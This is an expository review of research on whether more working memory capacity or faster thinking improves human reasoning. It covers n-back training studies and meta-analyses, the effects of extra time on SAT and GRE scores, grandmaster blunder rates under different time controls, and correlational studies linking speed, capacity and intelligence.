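Offloading can weaken later memory. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* describes experiments in which people copied a pattern too large to hold in mind. They could memorize more of it at a time or offload by looking back more often. The researchers varied how long offloading took, then gave people an unexpected memory test. Offloading improved the copying but left people with a worse memory of what they had copied. Someone who writes down every step might solve a problem sooner but remember less that could help with the next one. Cowan's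 account of chunking gives a reason to worry about this, since people need to attend to several parts together to form a new chunk.

By Amdahl's law, writing on paper also becomes a bottleneck for someone who thinks much faster than they write. If a multiplication takes 20 seconds of thinking and 10 seconds of writing, thinking ten times faster only reduces the total from 30 seconds to 12. A fast reasoner with enough working memory to skip the writing could finish in 2 seconds.

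### Seeing several relations together

A person can write down any number of facts but still has to take in enough of them at once to notice how they fit together. In Halford's experiment, people could only guess at five-way interactions even though the graphs were in front of them.

In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) argues that the limit on working memory applies to "bindings", the temporary links between items or between an item and its place. People memorized lists of words and were then tested on one word. As the lists got longer, they got worse at remembering where each word had been, but not at remembering which words they had seen. They mostly erred by choosing a word from the wrong place in the list, and rarely chose a word that hadn't been in it.

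People can also write bindings down. A note that says "47 × 6 = 282" records both the number 282 and where it came from. But people can write down a relation only after they have noticed it, and to notice it they usually have to think about its parts together. Suppose a detective has a wall covered with 50 facts about a case. If the solution depends on a connection between two of them, she has only 1,225 pairs to compare. If it depends on five facts that mean nothing until she considers them together, there are over two million possible groups, and she may not recognise the right one even when she looks at it.

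Working on paper may be enough if someone knows a method for splitting the comparison into small steps, like the repeated subtraction for five-way interactions. When nobody knows such a method, a larger working memory might let a person see something they could never work out on paper.

### Training on the n-back task

The most direct way to find out what extra working memory would do is to increase it, and many researchers have tried to do this by training people on the "dual n-back" task. A person watches a square appear in different positions while listening to a series of letters. On each turn, they decide whether the position or the letter matches the one from *n* turns earlier. With *n* = 2, they must remember the last two positions and letters and update them each turn. As they improve, the program raises *n*.

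Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, had people practise the dual n-back task for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. The trained groups improved more on a matrix test than people who did no training, and those who trained for longer gained more. Training explained 7% of the variation in intelligence scores at the end. The result attracted a lot of interest because the matrix test looked nothing like the training.

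There were two reasons for caution. First, the comparison groups had nothing to do between tests, so the trained people may have improved only because they tried harder the second time or expected to do better. Second, the trained people could repeat longer lists of digits but didn't improve on reading span, a standard measure of working memory capacity. If training had raised their capacity, their reading span should have improved too.

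Two later studies gave some of their comparison groups another activity. In 2012, Chooi and Thompson had these groups do an n-back task that never got harder. After 20 days, people doing the adaptive version had improved at that task by 44%, but they had gained no more than the comparison groups on a span task or a matrix test. In 2013, Redick and colleagues compared 20 sessions of n-back training with 20 sessions of a visual search task, measuring fluid intelligence with eight tests instead of one. The n-back training produced no significant benefit, and the group's scores fell slightly on six of the eight tests.

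*Working memory training in healthy young adults* describes a six-week trial in which one group trained their working memory, another trained their processing speed, and a third did no training. Both trained groups got much better at their own exercises. Scores on several tests of memory and intelligence rose in all three groups, probably because people were taking the tests a second time. Without the untrained group, the researchers might have credited these gains to the training.

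Some studies still report success. In *Improving fluid intelligence of children through working memory training*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) gave 20 children 20 days of training and found that their fluid intelligence improved relative to 20 untrained children. But the untrained group again had no alternative activity, and a comparison this small is unreliable. A simple comparison of two groups of 20 has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take more than 1,500 people in each group. *Reliable gains* argues that studies of training and fluid intelligence have generally been far too small.

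### Combining the training studies

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, which partly makes up for the small size of each one. They usually report the benefit of training as *g*, the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, a *g* of 0.1 is 1.5 points.

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Hagemann and colleagues summarize the results:

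| What people were tested on | Benefit of training (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Tasks nearly identical to the training | About 0.8 |
| Other working memory tasks | About 0.3 |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | Under 0.1 |

The newest meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers 55 studies with 3,492 people. Its results are slightly more favourable to training on "updating" tasks such as n-back, in which people keep replacing what they remember, than to training on span tasks, in which people hold a list and then recall it. Updating training improved span by 0.18, while span training improved updating by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. For abilities outside working memory, including intelligence, mathematics and processing speed, the benefit was 0.12 from updating training and 0.01 from span training.

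Fu and colleagues suggest that updating helps more because it is more demanding. However, the differences between the two kinds of training were not quite statistically significant for adults and children combined. The analysis also included studies whose comparison groups did no training, so some of the 0.12 may come from effort or expectations. People who trained for more than five hours didn't benefit significantly more than those who trained for less, which is hard to reconcile with the dose effect that Jaeggi and colleagues reported.

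According to the Psychonomic Society's *Working memory workout*, a meta-analysis by Soveri and colleagues found that n-back training greatly improved performance on other n-back tasks but had only small effects on everything else. The benefit for fluid intelligence was no smaller than for other working memory tasks. If training worked by raising capacity, performance on the working memory tasks should have improved more.

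### Did training raise capacity at all?

These results could mean that extra working memory doesn't help people reason. They could also mean that training doesn't increase working memory, in which case the studies never tested whether having more would help.

There is good evidence for the second explanation. Several of the controlled studies found no improvement on span tasks that people hadn't practised. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, which combines six earlier meta-analyses of different kinds of training, does find a small improvement in working memory, but even that may not reflect a larger capacity. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory* raises the possibility that people learn strategies that work only for certain tasks. Sidney Smith's method of recoding binary digits, for example, would not have helped him remember faces.

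*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports that, before training, people who were better at the dual n-back task also did much better on tests of fluid intelligence. Training then improved their n-back scores but not their intelligence scores or their performance on two other working memory tasks. Practice seems to have raised the n-back score without changing the ability that had made it a good predictor of intelligence scores.

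Even if training raises capacity slightly, the effect on reasoning would be hard to detect. Suppose raising capacity by one standard deviation improves reasoning by half a standard deviation, which would be a substantial effect. Training that raises capacity by 0.15 standard deviations should then improve reasoning by less than 0.08, or about one IQ point. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues' result of under 0.1 is therefore compatible with capacity mattering quite a lot.

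The strongest evidence against a link between working memory and reasoning would come from people whose working memory clearly improved while their reasoning stayed the same. *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects on Intelligence* (Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka, 2017) reports something close to this. Of the 69 children aged 8 to 10 in the study, the 42 who did ten training sessions improved their working memory but not their intelligence scores. But with so few children, the study could easily have missed a gain of one or two IQ points.

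## Tests, experiments and game records that change thinking time or speed

Training has not reliably increased working memory capacity, but it is easy to give people more time to think. Extra time is a good substitute for extra speed, because thinking uniformly *k* times faster with a deadline of *T* is equivalent to thinking at the old speed with a deadline of *kT*.

### How extra time differs from extra speed

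The equivalence applies only to thinking, and most tasks also involve some physical work. Suppose someone taking a one-hour test spends 50 minutes thinking and 10 marking answers. If the test lasts two hours, marking still takes 10 minutes, which leaves 110 for thinking. If they instead think twice as fast but mark answers at the same speed, they do 100 minutes' worth of thinking in the hour. Giving people extra time therefore slightly overstates the value of faster thinking. The overstatement is larger in an essay exam, where people spend much of their time writing.

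Fatigue probably has the opposite effect. In 2001 the SAT, an American college admissions test, took three hours, so a student given double time could be there for six hours. Someone who thought twice as fast would do the same amount of thinking in three. They might be just as mentally tired, if that depends on the amount of thinking done, but they would be less hungry and stiff.

Extra days or weeks on a hard problem also allow for sleep and perhaps a useful conversation, which faster thinking alone doesn't provide.

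People also have to use the extra time. *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance* (Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier study in which extra time raised students' scores if they were told to work carefully and take their time, but not if they were told to work at their normal rate. A faster thinker could waste the advantage in the same way, by finishing early.

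### Extra time on admissions tests

When these experiments took place, the SAT and the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, both reported verbal and maths scores on a scale from 200 to 800.

For *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2003) removed questions from a 30-minute section of the real SAT, giving students more time for each one. The section didn't count towards students' scores, but they didn't know which section it was, so they had good reason to do their best on all of them. Cutting a verbal section from 35 questions to 23 raised the average time per question from 51 seconds to 78, and cutting a maths section from 25 to 17 raised it from 72 seconds to 106. The researchers then compared scores on the questions that the long and short versions shared.

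With about 50% more time per question, students' verbal scores rose by less than 10 points and their maths scores by less than 30. Bridgeman (2012), in *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?*, puts the average maths gain at about 20 points, or roughly two more correct answers on a 60-question test.

Extra time on SAT maths helped the strongest students most. In an analysis of about 100,000 test-takers described in Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT*, high scorers could expect almost 35 more points in maths with 50% more time. Students who scored 400 or below gained nothing, and in two of the four maths sections that Bridgeman and his colleagues studied, extra time lowered these students' scores.

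Bridgeman explains that the hardest questions usually came near the end, where weaker students often ran out of time. With more time, they reached these questions and got them wrong, which lowered their scores because the SAT at the time took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Random guessing on five such questions would have lost them nothing on average, since one right answer and four wrong ones total 1 − 4 × ¼ = 0. These students did worse than if they had guessed at random, presumably because they worked out a wrong answer, found it among the options and chose it with some confidence.

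Mandinach and colleagues tested larger increases by randomly assigning high school students to take a practice SAT with standard time, 1.5 times the standard or double time. They removed students who seemed not to have tried. Among the 1,665 students without a learning disability or attention disorder, those of middling ability scored about 43 points higher in maths and 29 higher in verbal with 1.5 times the standard time and separately timed sections. The high-ability group gained about 18 points in verbal. The low-ability group gained almost nothing in either subject.

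The 43-point gain is larger than Bridgeman's average, but it is less precise because it comes from groups of only about 140 students. More surprisingly, middling and strong students in both subjects did no better with double time than with 1.5 times the standard, and their average scores were slightly lower. Boredom may have contributed. The double-time students also had to divide three hours among three sections themselves, and some may have done this badly.

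Allowing 50% more time raised scores even less on the GRE. *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores* (Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline, 2003) reports a gain of about seven points on each score among 15,948 people tested. This time, weaker candidates gained slightly more in maths than stronger ones. One possible reason is that the GRE then adjusted its difficulty to the candidate, so weaker candidates may have faced fewer questions that were far too hard for them.

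People also seem to write better essays when they have more time. In *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, about 300 people each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60, and did significantly better with 60. People who described themselves as slow gained no more than people who described themselves as fast. Some of the gain may come from having more time to write sentences down, and a faster thinker would not have that extra writing time.

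### Why the gains are small

Extra time can only help with problems that a person could solve but hasn't solved yet. Let *F(T)* be the share of problems that someone can solve if they spend up to *T* on each. Doubling the time then raises their success rate by

*F(2T)* − *F(T)*,

which is the share of problems that take them between *T* and *2T*.

Suppose a test has ten questions. A student can solve seven of them in two minutes or less and one in three minutes, but would never solve the other two. With two minutes per question, the student gets seven right. With four minutes, the student gets eight right, and more time doesn't help. The time the student needs for each question determines how quickly the score rises with extra time, up to a maximum set by the number of questions the student can solve at all.

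Results from the SAT may not generalize well, because test designers try to make sure that time doesn't matter much. According to Mandinach and colleagues, the company that produced the SAT considered a time limit generous enough if virtually everyone answered at least 75% of the questions and 80% of students reached the last one. Few questions on such a test take a student only slightly longer than the limit allows. Problems that scientists have failed to solve for years may be quite different, since nobody chose them for being solvable in a minute or two.

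*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), a review for England's exam regulator, covers 37 studies. Most found that extra time helped at least some students, but the benefit varied too much between tests and groups for the review to give a general figure. In one study, extra time raised scores much more on a reading comprehension test than on a vocabulary test. That makes sense, because a person can use the time to reread a passage but can't work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word by looking at it longer. In another study, limiting people to 70% of the average time needed increased errors on some harder problems but not in simple arithmetic.

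Many of these studies compare students with and without learning disabilities, which is useful here because some of the students with disabilities know the material but work slowly. In a 1997 study by Alster, two groups of 44 students took one algebra test with a 12-minute limit and another with no limit. With no limit, the students with learning disabilities scored about as well as the others did in 12 minutes. The others' scores changed little when the limit was removed, so time was the main obstacle only for the students with learning disabilities.

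### Answering first and reflecting afterwards

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

Psychologists long used this problem to show that quick intuition gives the wrong answer and slower reflection corrects it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this idea with a "two-response" method. People first had to answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little time or working memory for reflection. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked to give a final answer.

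Many of the people who were right at the end had been right from the start, and most of those who were wrong at the start stayed wrong. Reflection corrected some answers, but fewer than we would expect if it were the main way people reached the right one.

People may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given, in which case the method underestimates what reflection can do. A few seconds may also be enough for a fast reasoner to do the sum properly. Still, the people who stayed wrong had unlimited time for a calculation that takes perhaps ten seconds. They didn't use the time because 10 cents seemed right, and thinking faster wouldn't have changed that.

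The relationship between time and accuracy also depends on whether a task requires deliberate steps or runs mostly on habit. Engelhardt and Goldhammer (2019), in *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information*, describe research in which people who took longer over a problem-solving task were more likely to get it right, while in reading the quicker people were more likely to be right. A skilled reader recognizes words automatically, which leaves more working memory for the meaning of the text. This suggests that speed often comes from having practised the component steps, and that the same practice improves accuracy, but it doesn't show that slow readers would improve if they hurried.

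### Grandmasters with less time

Chess is useful for studying thinking time because players care about winning, many games are recorded, and a strong program can check every move.

In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games that top grandmasters played under three conditions. In classical games, they had about three minutes per move on average. In rapid games, they had less than 30 seconds. In blindfold games, they had about the same time as in rapid games but couldn't see the pieces. Chabris and Hearst used a chess program to count blunders, which they generally defined as moves that were worse than the program's choice by at least 1.5 pawns. (Chess players measure advantages in pawns, and a lead of 1.5 is often enough to win.)

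| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Classical | 5.02 |
| Rapid | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst found that players made 36.5% more blunders in rapid games than in classical games, where they had more than six times as long. They concluded that time to look ahead matters a lot in expert chess. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if players' skill came mainly from searching through future moves, losing five-sixths of their time should have hurt them more. He thinks grandmasters depend mostly on recognizing patterns. *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) gives an example of how this could work. A player who notices a column with no pawns immediately thinks of moving a rook there, without searching for the idea.

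Gobet also points out that the difference is only 0.183% of all moves. In a game of 45 moves by each side, the two players together would make about 0.45 blunders at the classical rate and 0.62 at the rapid rate, so the extra time prevents roughly one blunder every six games. That seems worth having at this level, because a single blunder can lose a game.

His main argument has another weakness. The search-depth formula implies that even a player who relied entirely on search would lose little depth from a sixfold cut in time. Practised players of four-in-a-row are estimated to consider about 3.6 options per move. If chess players consider as many, having six times as long lets them look only about 1.4 moves further ahead. We might expect a modest increase in blunders from someone who searches selectively, so these figures can't show how much of chess skill is recognition and how much is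 search.

Going from rapid to classical speed cut blunders by 27%. If each doubling of thinking time helps equally, that is roughly 11% fewer blunders per doubling.

Gobet also makes reasonable criticisms of the measurements. The program mostly detected blunders, but strong players may lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through these. The statistical test treated every move as independent, but one blunder can easily lead to another, and a few players may have made most of the blunders.

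### Playing several opponents, or playing blind

Gobet and Herbert Simon had earlier studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight members of a national team at once. He divided his attention among the boards, so he had far less time per move than his opponents.

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating system, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points. Gobet reports that Kasparov's median performance in these matches was 2682. His normal rating was between 2700 and 2800 for most of that period, so he seems to have lost roughly 20 to 120 points. He still played better than nearly everyone else in the world.

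Chabris and Hearst objected that the original paper didn't report how much Kasparov's results varied. The middle half of his performances spanned about 200 points, so the estimate of the loss is imprecise. Kasparov could also steer towards positions that he knew well or that didn't require much calculation, so the matches may not show how much worse he would have played from a random position.

Blindfold chess helps separate the effect of memory from that of thinking time, because players get about as long as in rapid chess but have to keep track of the position in their heads. Chabris and Hearst found no reliable difference in how often players blundered in blindfold and rapid games, which would mean that grandmasters hardly need to see the board.

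Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked this with a stronger program and added games from later tournaments.

| Tournaments | Rapid: blunders per 1,000 moves | Blindfold: blunders per 1,000 moves | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | 7.21 | 9.02 | 25% |
| 2002–2007 | 5.84 | 8.42 | 44% |

The difference was clear in the later games, but in the earlier games it was significant per move and not per game. Playing without sight of the board therefore seems to hurt grandmasters' play about as much as losing five-sixths of their thinking time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different programs, and Gobet notes that players may choose safer moves when they can't see the board. Most people would do much worse without the board, since they don't have a grandmaster's chunks and would have to remember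 up to 32 separate pieces.

Jeremic and colleagues also found that blunders in rapid games fell by 19% between the two periods. Jeremic, a grandmaster, thinks this was mainly because tournaments worldwide shortened their time limits from 2000 and players learned to think well in less time. The later players also had higher ratings, though he thinks ratings had risen generally. If he is right, practice at playing quickly made up for much of the lost time.

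### When an extra minute is useful

In a blitz game, each player has about five minutes for all their moves. Over 40 moves, that is 7.5 seconds per move, one twenty-fourth of the time in classical chess. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* argues that if fast processes such as recognition explain most of chess skill, the best players at normal speed should also be the best at blitz. It adds that less time to search should bring strong and weak players closer together.

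Differences in skill predict results less well as time limits get shorter, among both strong and weak players. Part of a strong player's advantage therefore seems to depend on having time to think. But some of the effect may be luck, since hurried players make more random mistakes, which make any contest less predictable.

Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used a huge collection of online games but looked only at positions with very few pieces left, for which computers have calculated the result of every move under perfect play. They could therefore tell for certain whether a move threw away a win or a draw. They measured a position's difficulty by the share of legal moves that would be blunders, so a position where 19 of 20 legal moves throw away the win counts as much harder than one where only one does.

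In chess, the difficulty of the position predicted mistakes better than the player's skill did, and the time available mattered least. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports that time pressure had basically no effect on error rates unless players had less than 10 seconds to make a move.

Positions with few pieces probably understate the value of time, because players often either know the winning technique already or can't work it out in another minute. Players also control their own clocks, so someone with plenty of time left may have it because they move carelessly. But the result fits the extra-time studies quite well. More time helps people up to a certain point, after which they need knowledge they don't have.

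*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that people spend longer on positions where further thinking is more likely to improve their move, and that stronger players do this more. This is one reason to expect diminishing returns from extra time, because if players already spend their time where it helps most, any extra time goes to positions where it helps less.

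Practice can deepen a search without increasing thinking speed. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found that more experienced players of four-in-a-row planned further ahead than less experienced ones. With about 3.6 options per move, looking one move further through speed alone would require thinking about 3.6 times as fast. Experienced players presumably planned further ahead by recognizing good and bad positions more reliably. Having less time to think makes the search shallower, as in the game with the scrolling grid of disks.

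### Making the brain itself faster

None of these studies changed how fast anyone's brain worked. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tried to do this with nicotine, to see whether speeding up simple mental operations would raise scores on a test of mental ability. They gave the nicotine through the skin in a double-blind experiment, so neither the participants nor the testers knew who was getting it at the time. People got faster but didn't score any higher.

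By contrast, the earlier experiment in *Smoking and Raven IQ* found that people scored higher on the Advanced Progressive Matrices in a session when they smoked than in one when they didn't. But people know whether they are smoking, so their expectations may affect their scores, and regular smokers who have gone without a cigarette may be irritable and distracted. Schubert and colleagues' design deals with expectations much better, so their result deserves more weight.

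The experiment is still weak evidence against the value of speed, because the speed-up was probably tiny. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* puts nicotine's benefits for movement, attention and memory at between 0.16 and 0.44 standard deviations. If the effect on speed is 0.3 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of people's reaction times is about 15% of the average, nicotine would make someone about 4.5% faster. In the SAT experiments, 50% more time raised maths scores by about 20 points, so at the same rate 4.5% more would raise them by about two. Detecting a difference that small between two groups would require tens of thousands of people in each. The experiment rules out the idea that a slight increase in speed makes people much more intelligent, but it couldn't have shown whether doubling their speed would help.

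Nicotine may also do more than speed up thinking. ScienceNordic reports a study by a psychologist at the University of Copenhagen in which people given nicotine answered faster but less accurately. If nicotine makes people hurry their answers as well as think faster, the hurry could cancel out any benefit from the faster thinking.

### A rough returns curve

The studies measure different things, but they can be compared by how much one doubling of thinking time improves performance. The last column of this table assumes that equal proportional increases in time produce equal gains.

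| Task | Increase in time | Result | Rough value of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT maths, high scorers | 1.5 times | Almost 35 points | 60 points |
| SAT maths, average | 1.5 times | About 20 points | 34 points |
| SAT verbal, average | 1.5 times | Under 10 points | Under 17 points |
| GRE, either section | 1.5 times | About 7 points | 12 points |
| SAT, students at 400 or below | 1.5 times | No gain | None |
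| Grandmaster chess | About 6 times | 27% fewer blunders | 11% fewer blunders |
| Chess with few pieces, over 10 seconds left | Varies | Almost no change | Almost none |

Doubling the time seems to help most when people would otherwise have to stop partway through something they know how to do. This was true of students with learning disabilities on a 12-minute algebra test, and it is true of chess players with only a few seconds left. People who already have a reasonable amount of time, such as most SAT candidates and grandmasters in rapid games, gain something, but usually not much. Those who lack the necessary knowledge, or who are satisfied with a wrong answer, gain nothing.

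The gains from extra time also seem to level off quite soon. Students in Mandinach and colleagues' experiment had stopped improving by the time they had double time, and ordinary students hardly improved on the algebra test when they had no limit at all. So the gain of 34 points per doubling in SAT maths probably can't be extrapolated to 100 times as long, which would add over 200 points and turn an average student into an excellent one. For chess, the same calculation predicts that 100 times as long would cut blunders by a little more than half, which is more believable because a player can nearly always look further ahead.

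Nobody in these experiments or game records had anything close to 100 times their usual thinking time. A grandmaster who did would spend five hours on each move instead of three minutes. Correspondence chess players often had days, but they could also move pieces on a real board, consult books and sleep on a decision, so we can't tell from their games how much of the benefit came from the thinking.

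## Studies of differences between people

People differ in working memory capacity and processing speed, so researchers can check whether people with larger capacity or higher speed solve more problems. They usually report the answer as a correlation. A correlation of 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 or −1 means it predicts the other perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the scores have in common, so scores that correlate at 0.7 share about half of their variation.

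### Capacity and reasoning

In 1990, Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal gave four groups of people reasoning tests and working memory tasks. The correlations between reasoning and working memory were between 0.80 and 0.90, and the paper's title suggested that reasoning ability is little more than working memory capacity.

Later estimates vary much more. Hagemann and colleagues describe three from a dispute in 2005. Phillip Ackerman and his colleagues combined 86 samples and got an average of 0.48. Michael Kane and his colleagues got 0.72 from 14 data sets, with individual figures from 0.41 to 1.00. Klaus Oberauer and his colleagues then reanalysed the data and got 0.85.

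These figures differ partly because the researchers correlated different things. A person's score on a single span task depends on capacity, but also on luck and on skills that matter only for that task. If people take several tasks, researchers can estimate a "latent factor", which is whatever the tasks have in common. The figures of 0.72 and 0.85 are correlations between latent factors.

In an invented example, the latent factors for capacity and reasoning correlate at 0.72, but each explains only two-thirds of the variation in people's scores on a single test. The single-test scores would then correlate at 0.72 × ⅔ = 0.48. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two results, because Kane and his colleagues also used only studies of fluid intelligence, whereas the 86 samples covered intelligence more broadly.

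Latent factors can make the link between working memory and reasoning look too strong if the tests share content. One of Kyllonen and Christal's reasoning tests asked for the average workday of someone who had worked 16½ hours in five days. Their working memory tasks included calculations such as 8/4, and puzzles such as finding A when A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8. Someone who is good at arithmetic will do well on all of these, whatever their working memory.

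Differences in effort and mood can also inflate correlations. Chuderski cites a study in which the correlation between latent factors fell from 0.94 to 0.74 once the researchers accounted for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. *Working Memory, Fluid Reasoning, and Complex Problem Solving*, on the other hand, most likely underestimated its correlations, because its participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population.

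A correlation of about 0.7 seems a reasonable middle figure for latent factors, but the link looks weaker in raw scores. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) gave 295 French students three span tasks and 18 puzzles from the Advanced Progressive Matrices. Among those with no time limit, working memory capacity had a correlation of 0.32 with the number of puzzles solved. The average student solved 10.5 puzzles, and a student whose capacity was one standard deviation above average solved about one more.

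### Speed and intelligence

Most tests of processing speed are so easy that anyone could get every answer right with enough time, and people differ mainly in how long they take. A meta-analysis of 172 studies with 53,542 participants found that people with faster reactions tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Chuderski describes the link between speed and intelligence in such meta-analyses as moderate, and weaker than the link between working memory capacity and intelligence.

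*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) reports correlations for 1,176 people from a large brain-imaging project. General intelligence correlated at 0.25 with scores on a test of comparing patterns quickly and at 0.43 with scores on a card-sorting test. The card-sorting test also measures how flexibly people think, which may explain its higher correlation.

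Reaction time includes the time it takes to see a signal and press a key, neither of which seems to have much to do with reasoning. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, showed 200 people one, two or four boxes on a screen. A plus sign appeared in one of the boxes, and people pressed the matching key as fast as they could. They took 263 milliseconds on average with one box and 402 with four, and the extra 139 milliseconds come from having to choose.

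Overall reaction time correlated with reasoning at −0.42, meaning that people who reasoned better tended to respond faster. Borter and colleagues then split each person's reaction time into a part that was the same in all three versions and a part that grew with the number of boxes, and removed the effect of the reasoning test's time limit. The constant part barely correlated with reasoning (−0.07), while the part that grew correlated at −0.48. People who reason well therefore seem to be quicker at making choices, even very simple ones, rather than at everything.

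Recordings of the brain's electrical activity lead to a similar conclusion. After a signal appears, the activity recorded from the scalp shows a series of peaks, which researchers time by averaging many trials. According to *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences*, fluid intelligence is related to the timing of the later peaks, which reflect processes such as evaluating the signal and updating memory. In 2017, Anna-Lena Schubert and her colleagues reported that intelligence was much more closely linked to this timing than it usually is to reaction times. But updating memory is part of what working memory does, so the result doesn't separate speed from capacity very well.

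### From speed to capacity to reasoning

Astrid Fry and Sandra Hale proposed that as children grow up, they process information faster, which improves their working memory, which in turn improves their reasoning. Salthouse's theory of ageing describes much the same sequence for decline, with slower processing impairing working memory and then reasoning. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* mentions that faster processing may improve working memory by leaving more time to rehearse, as in the theory of decay and refreshing. However, the evidence that verbal material decays is weak.

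A single round of testing can't show whether thinking speed affects reasoning through working memory capacity. Suppose speed correlates with capacity at 0.5, an invented figure, and capacity correlates with reasoning at 0.7. If speed affects reasoning only through capacity, speed and reasoning should correlate at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The correlation should also be 0.35 if capacity affects both speed and reasoning, or if good reasoning improves capacity and capacity improves speed. Making someone one standard deviation faster would raise their reasoning by 0.35 standard deviations in the first case and have no effect on it in the other two.

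Chuderski reports that other abilities fully account for the link between speed and intelligence. This result fits the chain, in which speed affects intelligence only through working memory capacity, but it fits both alternatives equally well.

Studies that test people more than once are more useful because they can show which ability changes first. *A watershed model of individual differences in fluid intelligence* (Kievit, Davis and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which researchers tested 185 children aged 8 to 13 twice. In the best model, improvements in speed led to better working memory and then to better reasoning. Studies of older adults have likewise found that speed tends to decline before reasoning does.

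Slowing that appears before a decline in puzzle-solving is evidence that slowing contributes to the decline, but not proof. If ageing damages the brain in several ways at once, a test that measures milliseconds may detect the damage before a test with a few dozen puzzles does, even if slowing causes none of the later decline. Training studies test the link more directly. People who practise speed exercises have mostly become faster at those exercises without getting better at other things.

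Kievit and colleagues studied 555 people aged 18 to 87. A model in which the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect distant regions, affects speed and speed affects fluid intelligence fitted their data better than competing models. However, they measured each person only once. Such a wide age range can also mislead, because 80-year-olds are on average slower than 20-year-olds and worse at new puzzles, so the two abilities are correlated even if neither affects the other. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, avoided this problem by testing separate groups aged about 30, 50 and 69. They found that the strength of the link depended on age.

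The main alternative to speed as an explanation for these differences is control over attention, the ability to concentrate on what matters and ignore the rest. On this view, as Smolen and Chuderski (2015) explain in *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations*, people with poor control lose track of their goals and get distracted, so they do badly on both span tasks and reasoning tests.

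*Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention* (Cochrane, Simmering and Green, 2019) reports a study in which 42 children and 80 adults did 13 tasks, including one that required tracking several faces moving among identical ones. People who did well on this task and on another attention task also did well on a matrix test. These links disappeared once the researchers accounted for working memory, but working memory was still linked to the matrix test after they accounted for attention. This favours capacity over attention as an explanation for the matrix scores, although the tracking task measures how much people can attend to more than how well they ignore distractions.

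### Does capacity matter less with more time?

If people with a small working memory can make up for it by taking longer, capacity should predict reasoning best when time is short. Chuderski describes an experiment that found this pattern. Working memory and the reasoning tests shared 100% of their variation (a correlation of 1.0) when people had a strict time limit, but only 36% (a correlation of 0.6) when they had virtually unlimited time.

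One explanation is that people in a hurry have to take in the whole puzzle at once, while people with plenty of time can break it into parts and check each one. In that case, extra time partly makes up for limited working memory, and a uniform speed-up would do the same for someone facing a deadline. Another possibility is that the time limit changes what the test measures. People in a hurry rarely attempt the last puzzles, which need the most advanced reasoning, so their scores depend more on attention and short-term memory.

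Other researchers haven't found the same pattern. Gonthier randomly assigned students to have 10 minutes, 20 minutes or unlimited time for the 18 puzzles. Working memory capacity correlated with the number solved at 0.42, 0.34 and 0.32 respectively. These differences are in the direction Chuderski would expect, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. With about 100 students in each group, the correlation would have had to rise from 0.32 to about 0.55 for the difference to be statistically significant. In Chuderski's example, time pressure raises the correlation from 0.6 to 1.0. The same proportional increase here would have raised it to about 0.53. Gonthier found 0.42, roughly halfway between no effect (0.32) and an effect of that size.

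In the load experiments, having to remember something else lowered people's scores by about as much without a time limit as with one, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that time replaces capacity. Perhaps extra time helps with some kinds of puzzle and not others. It seems to make up for some lack of capacity, at least on some tests, but capacity still seems to matter when people can take as long as they like.

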